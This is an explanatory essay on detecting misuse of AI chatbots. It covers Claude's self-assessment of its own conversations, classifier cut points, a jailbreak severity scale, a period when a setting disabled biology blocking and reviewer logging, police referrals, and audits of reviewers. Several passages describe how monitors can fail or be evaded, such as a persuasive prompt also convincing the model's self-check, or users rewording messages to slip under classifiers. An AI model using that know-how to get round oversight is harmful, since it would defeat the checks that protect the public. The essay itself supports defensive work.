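In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was also asking Claude to check its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then gives:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
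- the type of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

This takes little compute because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory. It only has to process the instruction and generate a few words, whereas a separate guard model would have to process the conversation from the beginning. Recording refusals helps separate people who only tried to misuse the model from people who succeeded.

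At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those the classifier treated as high priority. The stronger classifier is a language model instructed to look for misuse, so a "false positive" is a conversation that only self-assessment flagged, and it may or may not be harmless. The number of flags per million conversations depends on how many the stronger classifier would flag, so the table shows three possibilities.

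| Flagged by the stronger classifier | Of these, also flagged by self-assessment | Other flags from self-assessment | Total flags from self-assessment | Share on which both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 9,999 | 10,077 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 10,770 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 17,700 | 44% |

In all three cases, self-assessment adds about 10,000 flags that the stronger classifier would not have raised, as many as the loose cut point does in the running example. A team with 1,000 review slots would have to start with the highest priority scores and work down. It could also use self-assessment as a first filter and run the stronger classifier only on the conversations flagged. In the example with 1,000, the stronger classifier would then run on only about 1% of conversations, but would miss 22% of the flags it would otherwise raise and 6% of the high-priority ones.

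An operator can't work out from these percentages how many truly harmful conversations self-assessment finds. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 80 but only 1% of the other 20, it finds about 63 of the 100. It may well find more, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Some of the test's false positives are therefore probably real cases.

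O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades Claude to help might also persuade it that the exchange is harmless. A small separate classifier understands less, but the user hasn't spent the conversation trying to persuade it. O'Shei expects most companies to keep both checks, and Zhang and colleagues also describe self-assessment as an additional layer.

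How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two checks miss the same conversations. A separate classifier that misses 30% of harmful conversations and a self-assessment that misses 22% would together miss 6.6% if their mistakes were independent, but 22% if every harmful conversation that got past self-assessment also got past the classifier. The overall figure of 78% doesn't show how much their misses overlap, because most of the conversations in the test probably involved no successful jailbreak. A test on successful jailbreaks alone would be more informative.

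The one-sentence explanation should help reviewers understand a long conversation quickly. But machine-written reasons can sway people's decisions, so an operator might show the explanation only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's real-time classifiers for Fable 5 deliberately block some requests that the company considers acceptable. In a post about the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

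| Category | Examples | Intended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

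The safety margin is the set of low-risk and benign requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow but blocks to be more certain of stopping the dangerous ones. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models.

In the cost formulas, widening the margin means lowering the cut point for automatic blocking. This makes sense if a missed harm has become more serious, as it does when the model is more capable, or if a wrongful block has become less serious. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so the user still gets an answer. In the cost example, an operator without reviewers blocks above 9.1%. If switching to a weaker model has a cost of only 50 for a harmless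 user, instead of 500, and prevents as much harm as a refusal, that cut point falls to 1.0%.

A margin can't solve high-risk dual use, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request, and no cut point can separate identical texts. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, so it plans to give trusted professionals access instead of relying on a more precise classifier.

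Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Users should see the greatest difference on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

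Anthropic could also have reduced fallbacks by 85% just by raising the cut point, so the reduction alone isn't evidence of a better classifier. The company says it checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no detection rate. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, two of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. If the new one still catches both harmful requests, precision rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. If it misses one, precision still rises to 0.7%, but recall halves.

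### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's post on cybersecurity also proposes an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks. It has four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it

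The assessor adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is assigned level 0 regardless of its other scores.

The scale grades how serious a jailbreak technique is, not how likely it is that a flagged conversation used it. A safety team could combine the two by ranking flags by probability times severity. If each level is five times as serious as the one below it, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1, so a conversation with a 1% chance of involving a level 4 jailbreak should rank above one that certainly involves a level 1.

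The last two axes measure how soon a jailbreak could cause harm, which is closer to urgency than to severity. Because the scale adds them to the other two, a powerful technique that almost nobody could find might reach the same level as a modest one that is already public, even though the public one probably needs a faster response. A team that used the level to set response times would benefit from keeping the discoverability score next to it.

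Assessors may raise the level if they think the scoring underestimates the risk, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. This prevents a company from playing down an embarrassing jailbreak to avoid delaying a product, but it also pushes levels upwards over time. If assessors could move levels in either direction, and raised ten of every 100 jailbreaks by one level and lowered another ten by one level, the average would stay the same. Under this rule only the ten increases happen, so the average rises. Hospital staff can become less responsive to alerts when too many are marked as severe, so a team that adopts the scale should watch how many jailbreaks receive the highest level.

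Levels also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, no other tool could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, and the same jailbreak would be level 0.

### Flags that reached nobody

The classifier's cut point made no difference for the 133 million contractor exchanges because flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. According to The Next Web, which bases its account on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), around 50,000 people were using Claude through platforms where they gave feedback on its answers, and outside vendors were responsible for vetting these users. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting meant only for internal use turned off the blocking of biological weapons content on these platforms, along with the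 logging needed for flagged conversations to reach reviewers.

If flags stop reaching reviewers, anyone watching the empty queue could mistake the failure for an absence of misuse. But a classifier produces false flags even when there is no misuse. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 13,000 of them on 133 million harmless exchanges, so if a platform of this size sends reviewers nothing for months, the system is almost certainly not working as intended.

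Staff later read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The review of the red-teaming group was weaker, because staff read only 30 of its 378 high-risk transcripts. If all 30 were innocent, as many as about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning. Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Misuse would also have been hard to spot in that role, since the job was to write harmful prompts.

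Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It nevertheless raised its February rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, calls this change quiet and retroactive. Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

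A second incident on the same platforms shows that a fast response time can be misleading. Contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Neither company has published how often its reviewers uphold flags, or whether that rate changes during a shift. The closest figure is for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who approved 93% of the prompts in which it asked permission to take an action.

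The 93% approval rate may be a sign of alert fatigue, but attentive users would also approve most actions if most were fine. If 1% of the actions were dangerous and users rejected only those, they would approve 99%. The 7% that users reject could include every dangerous action or none of them. Users may also reject an action because it is a poor way to do the task, not because it is unsafe. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would need to know how approval of risky actions changes as people see more prompts. It could also look at how long users take to decide.

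The figure means that the prompts interrupt people about 14 times for each rejection, which is a good reason to ask less often about low-risk actions. But it is a poor guide to misuse reviewers, who did not ask for the action they are reviewing and aren't waiting for it to finish. The people answering the prompts are more like doctors, who also get warnings about something they have just decided to do.

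### Referral to the police

Reporting a user to the police is probably the most serious action either company takes. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who, according to Canadian police, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the account without telling the police.

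According to O'Leary (2026), the flag went to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether the company should inform the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's head of global policy explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

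O'Leary writes that the criteria are now more flexible, because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence could be imminent. If people planning violence mentioned each of these half the time, independently of the others, a reviewer who required all three would refer only one in eight of them. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today.

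OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter, so apparently before the shooting. An operator that loosens its criteria can apply the new ones to cases it has already decided, starting with those that only just missed the old threshold. O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI did this. The user also got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

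Accounts differ on who decided not to contact the police. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes suits alleging that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to contact the police. OpenAI denies this. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) summarises the claim in British Columbia's September suit that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. If the allegations are true, the review queue worked and the alert failed after escalation, as at Target, so more flexible criteria for reviewers would not fix the problem.

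Even a correct referral may achieve nothing. The shooter was already known to local police, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The formula for the lower cut point can account for this possibility. If an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, and a referral prevents one attack in ten, referral is worthwhile above a 1% chance of an attack. These figures are invented, but with similar ones, nearly all referrals close to the cut point would concern people who were not going to hurt anyone. A company that waits for strong evidence of a plan is implicitly assuming that needless referrals do far more harm than this, or that the police are far less likely to be able to help.

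OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria made. It would be more useful to know how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found credible. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). It is also adding milder responses than referral, such as giving less information when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and ending chats that fixate on it.

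Three of Anthropic's referrals in 2026 became public. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two American cases, and *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports the Korean one.

| Place and month | Alleged message to Claude | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | The user had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target | Anthropic banned the account and told the police. The user said it was a joke, and had not been arrested or charged by 4 September |
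| Florida, October | The user would shoot up a sheriff's office | Deputies arrested the user, who faces a felony charge and reportedly said that Claude was like a diary |
| South Korea, November | The user would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. They found no explosives and judged that there was no danger |

The arrest report in the Florida case describes an automated flag, a human review prompted by the severity of the messages, and then a report to the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. In San Francisco, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson called this the safeguards process "working as intended". The delay is long for a threat to shoot someone, though it may reflect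 careful deliberation or a flag that waited over a weekend.

We can't estimate the precision of Anthropic's referrals from these cases, because the press doesn't hear about every referral, and a threat that didn't lead to a charge may still have been worth checking. In two of the three cases, the threat was against Anthropic, so its reviewers were judging a danger to their own colleagues and might have set a lower threshold than they would for a threat against strangers.

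### The privacy objection

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Companies also have people read conversations for reasons other than misuse, such as improving their models, so we can't infer the size of OpenAI's misuse queue from this claim.

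When harm is rare, most of the private conversations that reviewers read are harmless. In the running example, the band between the middle and strict cut points holds 900 harmless conversations and 30 harmful ones, so reviewers read 30 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The cost formulas can include this intrusion on users' privacy. If it counts as much as the reviewer's time, the cost of a review rises from 5 to 10, and the cut point between ignoring and reviewing doubles from 0.11% to 0.22%. A police visit harms a user far more than a review does. In the Korean case, a tactical unit stood by while officers went to the man's home.

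OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police contact can cause people and their families. O'Leary makes a similar point about protecting the vast majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic may give user information to the police in emergencies that involve a risk of death or serious injury. It also quotes lawyers and privacy advocates who worry that users often don't know how companies handle their conversations.

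Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for setting out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold, though Brinsa doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet about the American threats. The companies have a good reason to keep some of these details secret, since a person who knows the exact criteria can word messages to avoid them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of conversations people read, the share of referrals the police considered justified, or how long a threat waits for a reviewer.

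## An operator's own checks: finding missed cases and testing new cut points

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can measure precision but not recall, because they never see what the classifier missed. In the running example, the loose cut point flags 90 of the day's 100 harmful conversations. Even if reviewers read every flagged conversation, the operator would know of only those 90 and would calculate a recall of 100%. If a complaint revealed one of the other ten, the calculated recall would still be 99%.

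### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when most of the patients who get the definitive test had a positive first test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan that screens 500 people for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. It looks normal in the other 400, of whom only 40 have a biopsy and 5 turn out to have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the remaining patients have cancer at the same rates as biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the scan's recall is 57%.

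This correction counts each missed cancer ten times, so a single case can change the result a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which 10% got the definitive test. Its estimate of how well the first test ranked patients was about as precise as one from a study of 100 patients who all got the definitive test.

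Using a weaker check for negative results causes a related bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results got the definitive test for a blood clot. For the rest, the researchers relied on whether a clot came to light later. An operator does much the same if it assumes that unflagged conversations are harmless because nobody complained. Complaints are an even weaker check, because a patient with a clot will probably come back to hospital, but a user who got help with a crime has no reason to complain.

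### What a random audit can find

An operator can find missed cases directly by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. About 990,000 conversations fall below the loose cut point, and 10 of them are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 a day would include a harmful one about every 99 days.

An audit of unflagged conversations that finds no harmful ones still gives an upper bound on the share that are harmful. If that share is p, the chance that n randomly chosen unflagged conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ n.

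| Days of auditing 1,000 a day without a find | Upper bound on the harm rate | Most that could be missed each day | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2,970 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 99 | 48% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 30 | 75% |
| 297 | 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The operator will probably never get the result in the last row. If it misses 10 cases a day, it should expect to find about three of them in 297 days, and the chance of finding none is only 5%.

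The table also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful conversation they read. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and if the auditors caught only half, each figure for missed conversations would double. The audit would also use up the team's entire review capacity. Auditing 50 conversations a day would be more manageable, but it would find only about one harmful conversation every five and a half years. It would also displace 50 middle-band reviews each day, and those 50 conversations include 1.6 harmful ones on average.

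### Sampling more heavily near the cut point

An operator can find missed conversations faster by looking where they are most likely. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed conversations are among the 40,000 that score just below the cut point, and the other 2 are among the remaining 950,000. If auditors draw 900 of their 1,000 daily conversations from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find a missed conversation every five or six days on average.

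To estimate how many conversations were missed, the operator weights each of these finds by the number of conversations it represents. A sampled conversation near the cut point represents 44, and one from further down represents about 9,500. After 30 days, the auditors should have five or six finds near the cut point, which works out to about 8 missed conversations a day.

However, the operator learns much less about low scores this way. It has read only 3,000 conversations from the larger group in those 30 days, so even if all of them were harmless, the group could still contain up to 950 harmful conversations a day. A uniform sample would have put that limit at about 99. Finding one harmful conversation in the larger group would add more than 300 a day to the estimate, the same fragility that Cronin and Vickers found. Sampling near the cut point therefore helps the operator decide whether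 to lower it slightly, but it is a poor way to find misuse that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

Pinterest uses a smoother version. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views times its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the paper's simulation, sampling by the fourth power of the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself.

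Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the idea on a keyword filter for toxic comments. The filter was right about nearly 95% of comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate that recall, they sorted the unfiltered comments into bands using a separate classifier's scores, labelled a few from each band, and then labelled more from the bands where the labels varied most. The best versions of this approach needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample. With a poor classifier, the approach would have needed more labels, but the estimate would still have been unbiased because people supplied the labels. However, 4.1% of the unfiltered comments were toxic, so the reduction in labelling may not carry over to a rate of 1 in 99,000.

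### Using a model as the first auditor

Pinterest can collect 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy because a language model does most of the labelling. When harm is rare, the model's false positives are the main problem. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, about half of its positives are false.

In the running example, suppose a model reads 100,000 unflagged conversations a day, correctly marks 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest. It would mark about 100 harmless conversations a day and find about four missed cases every five days. Reviewers could check everything it marks with a tenth of their capacity, and would find about 80 times as many missed cases as they would by reading 1,000 random conversations a day.

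This works only for harm that the auditing model can detect. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used one classifier both to filter responses and to judge the results, and warns that the measurements therefore share the filter's blind spots. Two different models may also share some blind spots, so an operator still needs leads from complaints, investigators and people who deliberately attack the system. In *SafeChat*, a 2026 talk on the moderation system of the food-delivery company DoorDash, Pereira says the company learned this way that its first classifier was passing abusive abbreviations as safe, so they never reached a more capable language model that might have detected them.

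### Checking the reviewers

An operator can measure reviewers' consistency by giving some conversations to a second reviewer who sees neither the first verdict nor the classifier's score. The sample should include dismissed flags. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful conversations in the middle band, about one dismissal in 300 there is wrong. A second reviewer who checked 100 of those dismissals a day would find an error about every three days.

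Raw agreement is misleading when most conversations are harmless. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 30 as harmful, but only 15 are the same. They agree on 97% of the conversations, although each confirms only half of what the other found. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

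Two people who each mark 3% at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so kappa is about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) therefore measure correctness separately, against items that policy specialists have labelled. Low agreement suggests an unclear policy or poor training, while high agreement with low correctness suggests that reviewers share a misunderstanding of the policy, which second reviews alone would never reveal. On Pinterest's set of adult content, taking the majority verdict of three reviewers raised recall by 4.0 percentage points over a single reviewer and lowered the false-positive rate by 2.8 points. These gains are modest for three times the work, so triple review makes most sense for serious actions.

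### Planted cases and airport baggage

An operator can use specialists' labels to test reviewers, and can measure how well they do in their normal work by planting known harmful cases in the live queue. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners get feedback from the machine when they find or miss a planted item, or raise an alarm on a bag without one. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

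In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variance in hit rates reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. By the standard formula they used, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and 0.9 would take about 390. The images also have to be hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%, or everyone scores about the same.

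Screeners who found more planted items also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between planted-item detection and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

A misuse reviewer who reads 100 conversations a day, three of them planted, would see 100 planted cases in about seven weeks and 390 in about six months. A team of ten such reviewers would see 600 in 20 working days, enough to measure a 90% catch rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. The operator could use the measured catch rate as q in the cost formulas, where it strongly affects the cut point for automatic blocking.

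Screeners may learn to recognise signs that an image was planted instead of learning to spot threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. By their ratings, 34% of the images looked wrong in some way, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying where no terrorist would hide it. That share was 65% for items planted among loose objects in a tray and 8% for items planted in bags.

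These flaws seem to have had little effect on hit rates. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but without that flaw the airport's miss rate would have risen only slightly, from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover implausible hiding places, which probably also make planted threats easier to find than real ones.

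Planted conversations could be easier to recognise than planted bombs, because a reviewer may notice an account with no history or a prompt that reads like a textbook example. An operator could reduce this risk by reusing confirmed cases with the personal details changed, giving each a believable account history, and retiring it before reviewers recognise it. The operator also has to make sure no planted case leads to a real ban or a call to the police.

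Planting harmful conversations raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are less rare. If 3% of the conversations in the lowest band are planted, the share of harmful ones rises from 0.22% to about 3.2%. The higher catch rate is a benefit as long as the planting continues, but it wouldn't apply to the band without planted cases. Planted cases also come from known kinds of misuse, so a team could find all of them and still miss a new kind.

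### Testing a new cut point

**Replaying past traffic.** The easiest test is to apply the new cut point to stored conversations. DoorDash's system lets teams do this and has people mark the results as right or wrong. Pereira suggests about 1,000 examples, because people who had to label more began to answer carelessly. If the harm is rare, 1,000 random examples would contain almost no true cases. Replay works better for raising a cut point than for lowering it, because nobody has reviewed the conversations below the old cut point. Replay also can't show how users would have responded to the new rule.

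An operator can instead run the new system silently, scoring live traffic while the old one still decides what happens. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an article about the same system, describes a two-week test in which DoorDash sent every image to an outside service. Staff reviewed the images it flagged and a sample of those it didn't, and rejected the service because it raised too many false flags. For voice calls, the company reviewed flagged conversations by hand and let the system act automatically only once the results were reliable.

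To compare two classifiers, reviewers need to read only the conversations that one flags and the other doesn't. Suppose each flags 1,070 conversations a day, and both flag 800 of the same ones. If the 270 that only the old classifier flags include 5 harmful conversations, and the 270 that only the new one flags include 12, the new classifier catches 7 more harmful conversations a day. The operator can learn this without estimating how many harmful conversations both classifiers miss, which is the hardest part of measuring recall. Reviewers shouldn't know which classifier flagged each conversation.

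**Comparing items on either side.** Items just above and just below a cut point are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what happens afterwards is probably an effect of the action taken at that point. This comparison can therefore help show whether acting on a flag prevents harm, which replay and silent tests cannot. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the method to a set of 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut point and deleted those above a higher one. After a deletion, the commenter broke fewer rules, and so did other people in threads of up to 20 comments. Hiding comments had little or no measurable effect. An operator might similarly find that one of its milder tiers achieves nothing, but the method measures effects only at cut points already in use.

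Randomly choosing which conversations to review gives stronger evidence, but it deliberately leaves some harmful content alone, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit it. These objections are weaker where reviewers can't read everything anyway. In the running example, they already leave 70 middle-band conversations unread each day. The operator could take the 140 lowest-scoring conversations in the band each day and randomly choose 70 to read. Over 100 days, if 1% are harmful, each group would contain about 70 harmful conversations. If 30% of the users behind them would misuse the service again within a month unless a reviewer stepped in, there would be about 21 repeat cases in the unread group and 2 in the other.

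The operator has to look for repeat misuse equally hard in both groups. If reviewers keep a closer watch on accounts they have already read, verification bias will make review look less effective than it is. The draw should exclude the most severe categories.

### Noticing drift

Scores, traffic and reviewers all change over time. An operator can track the number of conversations in each band, the precision of each band and the override rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. If precision is calculated only from the reviewers' verdicts, the override rate is 100% minus the precision and adds no new information. Blind second reviews and planted cases help show whether a change in these measures comes from the flags or the reviewers.

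Tian and colleagues make a similar distinction for the language model that labels Pinterest's content. They regularly retest it on a fixed set of items and on newly collected items. A worse result on the fixed set points to a technical fault, while a worse result on the new items suggests that the content has changed. An operator can do the same with its classifier.

| What changes | Likely cause | Response |
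|---|---|---|
| More flags, lower precision, same results on planted cases | A classifier update or a new kind of harmless traffic | Reset the cut points and measure precision again |
| More dismissals, worse results on planted cases | Tired reviewers or a misunderstood policy | Fix the workload or the guidance and keep the cut points |
| More flags, higher precision | More misuse | Re-estimate the base rate and consider a lower cut point |
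| Fewer flags, lower precision | Less misuse, or misusers who have learned to evade the classifier | Audit below the cut point before changing it |

The last row is the most dangerous to misread. Suppose half of the 40 harmful conversations in the top band start to score low because users have changed their wording. The band shrinks from 140 conversations to 120, and its precision falls from 29% to 17%. A team with a precision target would be inclined to raise the cut point, even though misuse has not declined and the classifier now misses more of it. The team would not see the change in the overall distribution of scores, because only 20 conversations in a million have moved.

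Operators also need to avoid reacting to chance variation. With 140 flags a day and a true precision of 29%, the precision measured on a single day will often range from 21% to 37%, so weekly figures are more reliable. Pinterest alerts a member of staff when a weekly average moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Staff then relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to specialists before accepting that the change is real.

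An operator has reason to set new cut points, even before its metrics change, when it updates the classifier or the chat model, rewrites a policy, launches in a new language, or gains or loses many reviewers. After a policy change, Tian and colleagues have specialists relabel the old test set, which shows how many labels the new policy changes before anyone enforces it. When Pinterest updates the model behind its risk scores, it runs the old and new versions in parallel and checks that they lead to the same estimate of harm.

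### When reviewers' labels train the next classifier

Reviewers' verdicts often become training data, so any automation bias in them carries over to the next classifier, as with the triage models that learn from security analysts. Suppose reviewers uphold all 40 correct flags in the top band but, swayed by high scores, also uphold 10 of the 100 false ones. Measured precision is then 36% instead of the true 29%, and the next classifier is trained on 10 harmless conversations labeled as harmful. If it gives similar conversations even higher scores, reviewers will be more inclined to uphold those flags, and the operator may conclude that the band is precise enough to block automatically.

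The choice of which cases to label can also distort a classifier. DoorDash first trained its model on ordinary messages and messages that people had reported. Since people reported only the worst messages, the model learned to give nearly everything a very high or very low score, and the team had to add milder examples to get useful scores in between. An operator can limit both problems by training on verdicts that reviewers recorded before seeing the score, and by including audited conversations that no classifier flagged. The operator should keep some of the audited conversations out of training so that it can test the new classifier on independent data.
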